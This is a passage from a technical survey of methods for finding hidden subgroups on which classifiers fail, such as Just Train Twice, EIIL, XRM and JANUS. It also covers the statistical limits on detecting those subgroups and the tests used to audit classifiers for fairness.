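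A model can make training errors for reasons other than bias. It may simply be too weak to fit the data, as Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, point out. They look instead for a way to divide the data so that a model trained on one part fails on the other:

1. Divide the examples at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a new model, the predictor, on the training part and measure its accuracy on the test part.
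3. Train a second network, the splitter, to send the kinds of test example that the predictor got right to the training part and the kinds it got wrong to the test part.
4. Divide all the data again with the splitter, and repeat from step 2 until the gap in accuracy stops growing.

Two penalties rule out trivial splits. One keeps about three quarters of the data in the training part, and the other keeps the mix of classes similar in both parts. Without the second penalty, the splitter could put all the wolves in the training part and all the huskies in the test part, and any predictor would fail on the test part.

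On MultiNLI, a standard language model scored 79.4% on a random split and 27.8% on the learned one. In a set of chemical compounds, the method placed 42% of the compounds that were active in one toxicity assay in the test part, but 83% of those that were also active in a second assay, whose results the splitter was not given. The fixed proportions limit the method's precision. If 5% of the examples conflict and the test part holds a quarter of the data, conflicting examples can make up at most 20% of that part.

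Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, divide the data into *environments*, parts in which the link between a feature and the label may differ. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Assign the examples to two environments so that the same output from the reference model goes with labels that differ as much as possible between them.
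3. Train a new model that does well in both. One option is *group DRO*, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently fares worst.

With a confident reference model, EIIL can amount to using an error set, which is how Creager and colleagues applied it to CivilComments. For example, among photographs that the model scores as 90% likely to show a wolf, EIIL can put the real wolves in environment A and the huskies in B, so that photographs with that score are always wolves in A and never in B. If it then puts the huskies in A and the wolves in B for photographs that score as huskies, A contains every correct answer and B every error. However, under the simplified criterion used for CivilComments, putting all wolves in A and all huskies in B scores equally well, although that split only reproduces the class labels.

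In *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022) object that a model may learn different biases at different stages of training, so relying on errors from one early stage can leave some biases undetected. They train a second network alongside the classifier. Within each class, this network divides the images into two parts so that the classifier's average confidence in the true class differs as much as possible between them. A penalty favours parts of equal size, because otherwise all the images could end up in one part.

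That penalty can lower precision. For example, a classifier might give the true class a probability of 0.95 for wolves on snow and 0.05 for wolves on grass, in a set of 1,000 wolves with 50 on grass. Minimising the combined loss then means maximising the gap in confidence between the two parts, multiplied by twice the smaller part's share of the images. Separating exactly the 50 wolves on grass gives a gap of 0.9 and a factor of 0.1, so the product is 0.09. Putting them in one half with 450 wolves on snow gives a gap of 0.09 and a factor of 1, so the product is also 0.09. The loss is therefore the same for a perfect split and one with a precision of 10%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can make the right assignment harder to find, but it improved their results overall.

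### When the first model memorises the minority

A large network can eventually fit every training example, including the conflicting ones. The ordinary model that Creager and colleagues trained on Waterbirds reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so its error set would have been empty. It still misclassified 40% of the new images in the worst group.

Suppose that further training corrects 60 of the 80 conflicting errors in the wolf and husky example and 30 of the 40 aligned ones. The error set shrinks to 30 photographs, of which 20 are conflicting. Precision is still 67%, but recall has dropped from 80% to 20%. Someone who inspected only the flagged photographs would not notice the drop in recall.

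The performance of Just Train Twice depends on how long its first model trains. On Waterbirds, it worked best with 40 to 60 passes over the training data. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) found that as training went on, a model's errors included a quickly shrinking share of the conflicting training examples, and that this share fell at different rates on Waterbirds and CelebA. Choosing when to stop usually requires validation data with group labels, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. The paper's own method records each example's loss after every pass and clusters these histories, so an example learned late still stands out after the model has memorised it. It makes two clusters per class and treats the smaller as the minority, so every class gets a minority whether or not it contains a hidden group.

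*Cross-risk minimisation* (XRM), from Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, judges each example by a model that did not train on it:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves, and train one of two "twin" networks on each.
2. At each training step, compare every example's label with the prediction of the twin that did not train on it. If they differ, replace the label with that prediction, with a probability that rises with the twin's confidence.
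3. Repeat with different training settings, and keep the pair of twins with the most changed labels at the end.
4. Mark every example whose original label at least one twin gets wrong. Each combination of class and mark is an inferred group.

With *K* classes and a confidence of *p*, the probability in step 2 is (*p* − 1/*K*) × *K*/(*K* − 1), which is 2*p* − 1 for two classes. If a twin is 95% confident that a wolf on grass is a husky, the label changes to "husky" with a probability of 90%. At 60% confidence, the probability is 20%. Each change removes an example that would have trained the other twin to classify by the animal, so both twins rely more on the background. On Waterbirds, almost all the changes affected the two conflicting groups. Pezeshki and colleagues found that the method needed both the separate halves and the label changes.

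### Newer designs: synthetic images, blur and gradients

More recent detectors still use a biased model but change how they obtain it or what they measure. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore et al., 2025) trains the biased model only on synthetic images, so that it cannot memorise the real ones. These images come from a generator trained on the biased data, which produces 1,000 per class. They mostly show the typical combinations, such as waterbirds over water. The biased model then classifies the real images. An image counts as conflicting if the model gets it wrong and the loss on it is more than three standard deviations above the average.

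This design suits datasets with strong correlations and small minority groups. Ciranni and colleagues expect the generator to reproduce mainly the bias when at least 95% of the examples are aligned. The loss filter can select at most a tenth of the examples, because no more than a tenth of any list of numbers can lie at least three standard deviations above its average.

They report that the classifier's errors distinguished aligned from conflicting images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on a set of faces. If accuracy here means the share of all training images marked correctly, these results are weak. Only 5% of the Waterbirds images and 0.5% of the faces conflict, so marking every image as aligned would be 95% and 99.5% accurate. At the reported accuracies, conflicting images would also make up at most about 31% of the errors on Waterbirds and 11% on the faces.

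Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurs each training image and flags those for which a fully trained model's answer changes. The method does not use the model's errors. Kumar argues that one shared rule covers the aligned examples, while the model has fitted the conflicting ones individually, so its answers on them are more fragile. The table compares the flagged images with the Just Train Twice error set, using shares implied by Liu and colleagues' figures.

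| Waterbirds training images | Number | Flagged by Just Train Twice | Flagged by blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 0.1% | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 38% | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 87.5% | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 13% | 3.5% |

Blurring flagged 462 images, of which 169 were conflicting, giving a precision of 36.6% and a recall of 70.4%. It found more conflicting images than Just Train Twice but also produced more false alarms. It also needed no stopping point. However, the test covers one dataset and one training run, and Kumar did not vary the strength of the blur.

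The result has another possible explanation. Blurring removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the colour of the background. If the model uses the bird's detail to classify a waterbird on land correctly, blurring leaves it with only the misleading background, and its answer changes. If this explanation is right, the method depends on the spurious feature remaining visible after blurring. A thin tube in a chest X-ray might not, and then the model's answers would change on aligned images instead.

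Errors can also reveal which feature misled a model, without labelling any examples. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, do this for a finished model that nobody can retrain:

1. They cut images into patches and break down the network's internal activity on them into about ten recurring patterns, called concepts. One might respond to birds' bodies and another to the sea.
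2. For each misclassified image, they compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which the internal activity would have to change to reduce the error. They take one step in that direction and leave the network itself unchanged.
3. They record which concepts the step switches on or off.

A waterbird on land already shows a waterbird's body, so the change that would move the network towards the right answer is often adding the sea. A concept scores highly for a class if the step tends to add it to images of that class that the network missed and remove it from images that the network wrongly assigned to that class. If the step adds "sea" to 70% of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of the landbirds classified as waterbirds, the score is the average, 0.65.

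On Waterbirds, concepts that scored above 0.55 came mostly from the background. On CelebA, where gender correlates with blond hair, the high-scoring concepts correlated only weakly with gender (0.16 on average, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts). The 0.55 cut-off may also produce false alarms. Vitry and colleagues report that no concept in an unbiased model scored above 0.7 on coloured digits, but some could have scored between 0.55 and 0.7.

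### Mislabelled and hard examples

A model that relies on the background can't distinguish a wolf on snow mislabeled "husky" from a real husky on snow. Both have a snowy background and the label "husky", and the model predicts "wolf" for both, which counts as an error.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs conflict, and 1% of the labels are wrong among both the aligned and the conflicting photographs. A model that uses only the background then misclassifies 99 correctly labelled conflicting photographs and 99 mislabelled aligned ones, so precision is 50%. The model's prediction for the remaining conflicting photograph counts as correct because the photograph's wrong label agrees with its background. When conflicting photographs are rarer, mislabelled ones make up a larger share of the errors.

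*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) deliberately mislabelled some examples and found that the scores from Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice no longer separated correctly labelled conflicting examples from mislabelled aligned ones. It proposed a score that ignores the label and measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. This score separated aligned from conflicting examples whether or not their labels were correct. It can work only if the model uses the animal to some extent, because a model that used only the background would be as confident about a wolf on grass as about an aligned example.

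Even a little label noise can disrupt training. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) describes a test with coloured digits in which 1% of the images received random labels. Learning from Failure collapsed after a few iterations and did not recover, while the other debiasing methods tolerated the noise. Each digit always had its own colour, so only the mislabelled images had a colour that did not match their label.

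Judging examples with a model that was not trained on them does not solve this problem. Pezeshki and colleagues note that a method for handling wrong labels uses nearly the same signal as XRM: a confident mistake on a held-out example. Wrong labels also increase the number of changed labels, which XRM uses to choose its settings.

Some correctly labelled examples are difficult for any model. In the earlier example, the 40 aligned photographs in the error set could all be badly out of focus. The same problem may occur on a larger scale in MultiNLI, where Just Train Twice flagged about 30% of the sentence pairs and only 2.2% of those came from the worst group. Judging whether one sentence follows from another is difficult even without a misleading word.

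Whether these are false alarms depends on what the detector is used for. Out-of-focus photographs are a hidden group that an investigator would want to know about. But a debiasing method gains little from repeating them in training if they don't contain the information needed for classification.

### Two explanations for the same data

Even with perfect labels, unlimited data and no difficult cases, the data may not determine which examples conflict. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a label and two features that predict it, the shape and colour of a digit. The table applies the paper's probabilities to 10,000 images collected at two sites, with no record of each image's site.

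| Which features match the label | Pooled data | Process A, site 1 | Process A, site 2 | Process B, site 1 | Process B, site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,375 | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 |
| Only shape | 1,125 | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 |
| Only colour | 2,125 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 |
| Neither | 375 | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 |

In process A, shape is the valid feature. It matches the label 75% of the time at both sites, while colour matches 80% of the time at site 1 and 90% at site 2. In process B, colour is valid and matches 85% of the time at both sites, while shape matches 80% at one and 70% at the other. Pooling the two sites gives the same data under either process.

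The conflicting examples are those whose spurious feature does not match the label. These are the 1,500 images with the "wrong" colour under process A and the 2,500 images with the "wrong" shape under process B. Only 375 images are in both sets. A detector that flagged the 1,500 images would have perfect precision and recall under A, but under B its precision would be 25% and its recall 15%, no better than flagging 1,500 images at random. The pooled data are identical under both processes, so no procedure that uses only those data can determine which process produced them.

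Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any pooled data of the kind they consider, another process with different valid and spurious features could have produced the same data. They also ran existing methods on digit images built in both ways, using test images in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy when shape is valid | Test accuracy when colour is valid |
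|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant learning with true site labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only the method with site labels did well in both cases. Site labels make it easy to tell the valid feature from the spurious one, because only the valid feature is equally reliable at both sites.

Despite this limit, an auditor can still measure where a classifier fails. If a classifier relies on colour, the auditor can establish that it fails on images whose colour doesn't match the label, whichever process produced them. But the auditor can't tell from the data whether relying on colour is a mistake. An investigator can look into the finding without answering that question, whereas a debiasing method has to assume an answer before it can change the classifier.

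### Assumptions that can break the tie

Most error-based detectors assume that the feature a model learns most easily is the spurious one. This is often reasonable, since backgrounds and colours tend to be easier to learn than the shapes of animals. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) builds the assumption into the model's design. The method trains a network on images without labels, then fits only a linear classifier to the network's features. Because that classifier has little capacity to memorise exceptions, the method uses its predictions in place of the missing group labels.

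The assumption fails when the easily learned feature is also the valid one. Colour, for example, is easy to learn and is a good way to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM followed by group DRO on two sets of coloured digits with identical pooled data. When shape was the valid feature, this combination scored 82%, compared with 67% for ordinary training. When colour was valid, it scored 40%, compared with 75% for ordinary training.

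EIIL can also fail when the spurious feature is easy to learn but the reference model learns something else. Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in a set of coloured digits, which changed how well shape predicted the label. With more than 20% wrong, the reference model learned colour, the spurious feature, and EIIL worked. With fewer than 10% wrong, shape predicted the label better than colour did. The reference model learned shape, and EIIL failed, although ordinary training did well. When they replaced the reference model with a rule that used only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level.

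Assumptions about easy features don't help if a group is missing from the training data. If the data contain no blue cubes, for example, a detector can't find errors on them. Tsirigotis and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the shapes of objects, leaving out some combinations of shape and colour. Most debiasing methods then did no better than ordinary training.

The alternative is to add information. ZIN, a method by Lin and colleagues, learns to divide the examples into environments using only details that often come with the data, such as the time or place of collection. It searches for the division under which the current model's features are least reliable, while training the model to use features that are reliable in every environment.

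Only some kinds of added information help. In the two-site example, the date of each image would help if the sites had collected their images at different times. If the dates were unrelated to the sites, colour would match the label about 85% of the time in both early and late images, and shape about 75%, so the tie would remain. The environments must also carry no information about the label beyond what the valid feature provides. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that checking this condition requires knowing the valid feature, which the method is meant to find. A person can supply that knowledge directly, for example that snow is not part of a wolf, but only after someone has noticed the snow.

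## Theory and simulation: missed groups and false alarms

A detector can miss a group that exists or report one that doesn't. Mathematics and simulation put limits on both kinds of error, whichever tool an auditor uses.

### Why fast searches can miss groups

Checking each attribute separately can miss a combination on which the classifier fails, as in the wolf and husky example. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern *fairness gerrymandering* in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). An auditor has to consider combinations of attributes to rule it out, and these soon become too numerous to list.

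An algorithm might find the worst-treated group without trying every rule. Kearns and colleagues proved that this task is computationally equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*. In agnostic learning, an algorithm gets labelled examples and a fixed family of rules, and looks for the rule that best predicts the labels. The labels can come from any source, so even the best rule may make many mistakes. The weak version only requires the algorithm to return a rule that is at least somewhat better than guessing whenever some rule in the family is noticeably better than guessing.

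An example shows why the two tasks match. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of 10,000 people as high risk, and a group of 1,000 contains 800 of those flagged. If membership made no difference, the group would contain 500, so the excess is 300 people, or 3% of the population. Now predict the classifier's decision from membership by guessing "flagged" for members and "not flagged" for everyone else. The guess is right for 800 members and 4,800 others, or 56% of the population. Whenever the classifier flags half the population, this accuracy equals 50% plus twice the excess. The group with the largest excess is therefore also the best predictor of the decision, so an algorithm for either task also solves the other.

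Auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which is hard in the worst case even for simple families of rules. Kearns and colleagues proved this equivalence for both decisions and false positive rates. They also point out that machine learning works in practice despite worst-case hardness, and that methods which solve "hard" learning problems on real data can also be used for auditing.

The worst case might need contrived data, so later work asked whether the problem is easy on well-behaved data. Hsu and colleagues, in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024), studied groups defined by *halfspaces*. A halfspace contains everyone for whom a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold, such as "twice age minus income is above 3". They found that even deciding whether a harmed group exists is hard. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of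 Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended the hardness to a simpler case. The features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and the threshold is always zero, so each group contains exactly half the population. A group's unfairness here is the gap between the share of people who are in the group and get the decision, and the share expected if membership made no difference. Even in this case, no algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the number of features *d* can guarantee finding a group with 1/*d*, or even 1/*d*¹⁰, of the worst group's unfairness.

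The proof constructs data that contain a hidden group. It uses a secret direction in the space of features and divides the space into thin stripes at right angles to that direction. The classifier's decision alternates between yes and no from stripe to stripe, starting with a yes on one side of the centre. Because the normal distribution thins out away from the centre, each yes stripe on that side contains slightly more people than the no stripe beyond it. If the stripes are a tenth of a standard deviation wide, about 52% of the people on that side get a yes, compared with 48% on the other, ignoring a little added noise. Anyone who knows the direction can measure this gap. Without it, telling the data from coin flips is as hard as *Learning With Errors*, a problem about noisy equations that several encryption schemes rely on being hard to solve. The result depends on that problem being as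 hard as cryptographers believe.

Real classifiers are unlikely to have a gap hidden this way. The hidden gap is also small, and large gaps may well be easier to find. For the related problem of learning halfspaces on normally distributed data, Huang and Juba cite algorithms that get within a constant of the best error rate in polynomial time. Hsu and colleagues turn learning methods of this kind into auditing methods. Their approach can certify a classifier as fair for the audited family of groups if the data pass tests of the assumed distribution and the audit finds no significantly harmed group.

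Most practical detectors are not guaranteed to find a group if one exists, so an empty result from a fast detector is weak evidence that there is none. SliceLine's exhaustive search does return the highest-scoring groups, but only among those defined by rules over recorded columns, and it can take very long when it can skip few rules.

### How many members a group needs

Even a perfect search can't establish a gap in a group that is too small. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time overall and 80% of the time in one group. An auditor who planned in advance to test this group wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's *power*), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

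If the group's true accuracy were 90%, the accuracy measured on *n* members would vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 0.3/√*n*. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a low result when it falls more than 1.96 standard deviations below 90%. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard deviation is 0.4/√*n*, and the measured accuracy falls below the cut-off 80% of the time if the cut-off lies 0.84 standard deviations above 80%. Setting the two expressions for the cut-off equal gives

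0.9 − 1.96 × 0.3/√*n* = 0.8 + 0.84 × 0.4/√*n*

and *n* is about 85.

A detector usually considers more than one candidate slice. With 1,000 candidates and no real gaps, tests at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test runs at 0.005%. This raises the critical value in the calculation from 1.96 to 4.06, and the group then needs about 240 members. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps, using the normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest numbers.

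| Accuracy in the group | Members needed for one planned test | Members needed with 1,000 candidates | Test set needed with 1,000 candidates, if the group is 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 315 | 920 | 92,000 |
| 80% | 85 | 240 | 24,000 |
| 70% | 24 | 64 | 6,400 |

The required group size depends much more on the size of the gap than on the number of candidates. Correcting for all 60 million rules in the earlier ten-column example would raise the requirement for a ten-point gap from 240 members to about 475. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the requirement.

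The figures in the table apply only if the slice matches the group exactly. If only 60% of the slice's members belong to the group, and the classifier is right on 90% of the others, accuracy in the slice is 84%. The slice then needs about 225 members for one planned test, or about 650 if there are 1,000 candidates. So even when an imprecise detector finds a group, the slice can have too few members for the auditor to confirm it.

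### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate everywhere, so there are no hidden groups. Splitting 100,000 cases at random into 1,000 slices of 100 gives an average of 10 errors per slice, but there is about an 86% chance that at least one slice contains 20 or more. That slice appears to have at least twice the normal error rate, and the difference would be highly significant if it were the only slice tested and had been chosen in advance. The expected number of errors in 100 new cases from the same source is still 10.

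Selection also exaggerates real gaps. A slice usually tops a ranked list partly because the classifier does badly on it and partly because the sample was unlucky, and only the classifier's poor performance carries over to new data. Larger slices reduce the problem. If each of the 1,000 slices had 1,000 cases, the worst would show an error rate of only about 13%. This supports setting a minimum slice size, as SliceLine does, but a minimum of 32 cases gives little protection.

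The remedy is *sample splitting*, which means finding the groups on one part of the data and measuring them on another. It requires a rule that assigns new cases to the groups already found. It also leaves less data for measurement, because only the second part counts towards the numbers in the table above.

Holstege and colleagues used simulations to test the remedy for their clustering tool. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 cases in five equal clusters, with two features whose averages differed between clusters. In one scenario, the score averaged 0 in every cluster. In the other, its average rose in equal steps from −1 in the first cluster to 1 in the last. In both, scores within each cluster had a standard deviation of 1. They repeated each scenario 1,000 times.

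When the clusters had no real differences, the tool still showed substantial gaps on the data it had used to form them, but not on new data. Real differences still appeared on new data, although the tests were slightly less likely to detect them. Holstege and colleagues attribute the false gaps to choosing clusters that maximise differences in the score. But the scores hardly affect where the published procedure splits the data, so much of the effect probably comes from ranking the finished clusters by score.

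Sample splitting alone did not keep the false alarm rate at 5%, because the tool tests several clusters. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in about 23% of audits. In the simulations, the uncorrected rate was also well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction lowered that rate to 5% or less but made real differences harder to detect.

### Which difference counts as a false alarm

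Whether a finding is false depends on the null hypothesis, the statement that a test can reject. Holstege and colleagues showed this by training a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict an outcome that was a coin flip in every cluster. The features carried no information about the outcome, but the model still picked up chance patterns in them. Its predictions therefore differed between clusters, and an ordinary t-test comparing the clusters' average predictions often found a significant difference.

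They compared this with a *permutation test*. It shuffles the outcomes among the cases, which breaks any link between features and outcomes, and records the differences in predictions that still arise. After 1,000 shuffles, the auditor can see whether the original difference is unusual. In the simulation, the permutation test avoided the t-test's frequent false alarms.

However, the t-test correctly detected that the model gave the clusters different predictions, even though nothing in the outcomes justified the difference. An auditor of decisions may care about this difference, because people experience the decisions rather than the process that generated the training data. The permutation test instead checks whether the difference is larger than a model trained on unrelated outcomes would produce. For predictions, it also requires retraining the model after each shuffle, which an outside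 auditor often can't do.

When accuracy was the score, the choice of test mattered much less. The t-test rarely gave false alarms, and the permutation test gave them at about the intended 5% rate. Holstege and colleagues caution that their simulated data were simple and did not cover cases with many features and few examples.

### Allowing a share of false reports

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. An investigator who can discard a bad lead may accept a few false alarms to find more real groups. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* allows this using p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k*/*m* times a chosen limit, and reports the first *k* groups.

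For example, suppose ten groups have the p-values 0.001, 0.008, 0.024, 0.041, 0.045 and five values above 0.2, and the limit is 10%. The cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The fifth p-value is below its cut-off of 0.05, so the procedure reports the first five groups, including the fourth, whose p-value is slightly above its cut-off of 0.04. Bonferroni at 10% would report only the first two.

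Statisticians say that this procedure controls the false discovery rate, a term used so far for slices that match no true group. Here, a false report is instead a group whose true gap is not above a stated tolerance, which may be zero. The *false flagging rate* is the expected share of such reports. A slice that mixes half of one failing group with half of another would count as a correct flag if its average gap were above the tolerance.

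### Decoys and the errors of a language model

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a list of yes-or-no properties of test questions, such as whether the question is long, fixed before anyone looks at the errors under analysis:

1. Divide the questions into a discovery set and a held-out set.
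2. For each property, compute the *lift* on the discovery set: the error rate on questions that have the property minus the error rate on the rest.
3. Create *decoys* by shuffling a property's yes and no values among the questions. Any lift a decoy shows is due to chance.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false reports is at most 10%, and keep the properties whose lift reaches it in either direction.
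5. Report a property only if its lift on the held-out set has the same sign and is at least 10 points.

With *L* properties and *K* decoys, the estimate in step 4 is

(*L*/*K*) × decoys that pass / properties that pass

If 5 of 41 properties and 1 of 100 decoys pass, the estimate is 0.41/5, or about 8%, and the threshold is acceptable.

A separate analysis shows how large the selection effect can be. It examined Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to questions from LongBench v2, a test of reading long texts, using 34 properties of the questions. On the discovery set, 20 of the properties had a lift of at least 10 points in either direction. Only one, a high density of phrases naming people, places or other entities, stood out from the decoys. The model's error rate on texts with this property was 36 points lower on the discovery set but only 5 points lower on the held-out set.

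The discovery result had a p-value of 0.008, which would look convincing for one planned test, but correcting for 34 candidates raised it to 0.28. The difference shrank from −0.36 to −0.05, which suggests that selection may have exaggerated the effect, but Repantis and colleagues note that this does not prove the true difference is zero. The sample had only 115 questions. If about half were held out and half of those had the property, the standard error of the second estimate would be around 13 points.

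They also measured how often JANUS reports something when there is nothing to find. They shuffled the errors 50,000 times in each of three audits and each time ran JANUS, as well as Benjamini–Hochberg followed by the same check on held-out data. In further simulations, they planted one property that raised the error rate by 10 points and counted how often JANUS confirmed it.

| Audit | Questions | False report with JANUS | False report with Benjamini–Hochberg | Planted 10-point gap confirmed by JANUS |
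|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up codes in linked tables | 160 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 150 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

In the LongBench setting, JANUS was more likely to make a false report from pure noise than to confirm a real 10-point gap. It reached about 80% power only for gaps of 36 to 37 points in the first two settings and 46 to 47 points in the third. This low power is mostly due to small samples. An ordinary test comparing error rates of 40% and 50% needs about 390 questions on each side for 80% power, but these discovery sets had at most 40. JANUS confirmed no property on MuSiQue or LongBench, but this is only weak evidence that moderate gaps are absent.

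Using fewer decoys can lead to more false reports because a small set can easily contain no extreme ones. If chance alone produces a certain lift in 1% of decoys, there is a 37% probability that none of 100 decoys reaches it, in which case the estimated share of false reports is zero. With 1,000 decoys, that almost never happens. In the LongBench setting, raising the number from 100 to 1,000 cut the rate of confirmed false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%. JANUS has no formal guarantee on this rate, and Repantis and colleagues found that it had no advantage over standard permutation tests with Benjamini–Hochberg.

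On the same answers, SliceLine returned LongBench slices with error rates of 85% to 93%, against 51% overall. These may be real weaknesses, but the search doesn't distinguish them from slices whose error rates are high by chance, like those in the random example above.

### Flagging groups with a guarantee

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, give a procedure with a formal guarantee for a fixed list of groups. The auditor sets a target, such as the overall false positive rate, and a tolerance, such as 5 points:

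1. For each group, compute the *disparity*, the group's average score minus the target.
2. Draw many new samples of the same size from the test data, with replacement, and recompute the disparity each time. This is the *bootstrap*, and it shows how much the disparity varies by chance.
3. Calculate the p-value for the hypothesis that the true disparity is no larger than the tolerance.
4. Apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values and flag the groups it selects.

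As the sample grows, the false flagging rate stays at or below the chosen limit. The proof assumes that the target is known, that no group is vanishingly small, that scores vary within each group, and that either the groups don't overlap or the score has only two values, such as right and wrong. The two-value option is useful for detectors like SliceLine, whose rules often overlap. Auditors usually estimate the target from the same data. Cherian and Candès expect the guarantee to hold in that case too, and in their simulations on US income data the rate stayed well below the 10% limit even when they broke the assumptions.

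When applied to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 as having a false positive rate more than 5 points above average. An audit by race alone would not have shown how widely the problem affected young defendants.

The list of groups must not depend on the errors in the data used for testing. If an auditor doesn't have a list, Cherian and Candès recommend finding groups on one part of the data, for example with a decision tree, and using the other part to decide which ones to flag. A detector can also be used to find the groups. The guarantee then covers the groups it returned, however it found them.

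Another of Cherian and Candès's methods lets an auditor choose groups after seeing all the data. It calculates bounds on the disparity that hold for every group in a family at once, even an infinite family, provided the family is not too complex. In one example, a model's prediction ranges were designed to contain the true value 90% of the time on average. They checked 1,275 intervals of the input and established with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1. Bounds like these can limit how badly a missed group could be faring, which flagging can't do. But the bootstrap has to find the most extreme group in every resample, which is again computationally difficult for rich families.

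These guarantees apply to large samples. A related method certifies groups as acceptable and is meant to limit the chance of any false certificate to 10%. In one simulation, that chance was 14.5% with 100 cases and 17% with 400, and it fell to 9.5% only with 1,600.

### Tests based on empirical likelihood

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the bootstrap with a method that reweights the data. Suppose a group has 100 test cases and 20 errors, and the hypothesis is that its true error rate is 10%. The cases normally have equal weights of 0.01. To make the weighted error rate 10%, the method reduces the weight of each error to 0.005 and raises that of each correct case to 0.01125. The further the weights have to move from equality, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis. The test statistic is

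−2 × (20 × ln 0.5 + 80 × ln 1.125) ≈ 8.9

If the hypothesis is true, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, so calculating a p-value doesn't require resampling. A value of 8.9 gives a p-value of about 0.003.

In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 cases, Tang and colleagues built regions designed to contain the true disparities 95% of the time. The regions contained them in 93.7% to 95.5% of runs, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for a bootstrap method from Cherian and Candès. A simplified version of the new method took about 2 seconds for a set of simulations on which the bootstrap took 50 minutes. For flagging, however, the new method's guarantee is narrower and covers only groups that do not overlap, so it would suit the separate clusters of Holstege and colleagues but not a list of overlapping rules.

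Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, adapt these tests to two purposes. *Violation certification* supports a formal finding that a gap exceeds the tolerance. At a 5% level, a group exactly at the tolerance has a 5% chance of a false finding in large samples, and the chance shrinks towards zero for any group with a smaller gap. *Sensitivity screening* gives early warnings, for cases where missing a problem is worse than an extra alert. With the paper's settings, the more sensitive of its two versions raises an alert for 12.6% of groups exactly at the tolerance and, however large the sample, for about 5% of groups well within it. An auditor who screened 1,000 groups with no gap at all should therefore expect about 50 alerts, which makes screening a poor basis for a public accusation or for inferred group labels.

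| Procedure | Groups it covers | What it limits in large samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni on held-out data | Any list fixed before the test | Chance of even one false report |
| JANUS | A fixed list of yes-or-no properties | No formal limit |
| Bootstrap with Benjamini–Hochberg | A fixed list, overlapping if the score has two values | Expected share of false flags |
| Simultaneous bounds | A whole family, with groups chosen at any time | Chance that any bound is wrong |
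| Empirical likelihood with Benjamini–Hochberg | A fixed list without overlaps | Expected share of false flags |
| Violation certification | One group, or a fixed list without overlaps if combined with Benjamini–Hochberg | Chance of a false finding, or expected share of false flags |
| Sensitivity screening | One group | Chance of an alert, with a higher limit at the tolerance |

### What a passed test leaves open

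None of these procedures guarantees that a flagged group is meaningful, because they test an average over whichever cases the auditor puts in it. The slice in the first section would easily pass a test of its 27-point gap, even though 100 of its 250 members were outsiders. The test would not reveal those outsiders or the group members that the slice left out. A test also cannot determine which of two features is spurious, since the same data can fit either answer.

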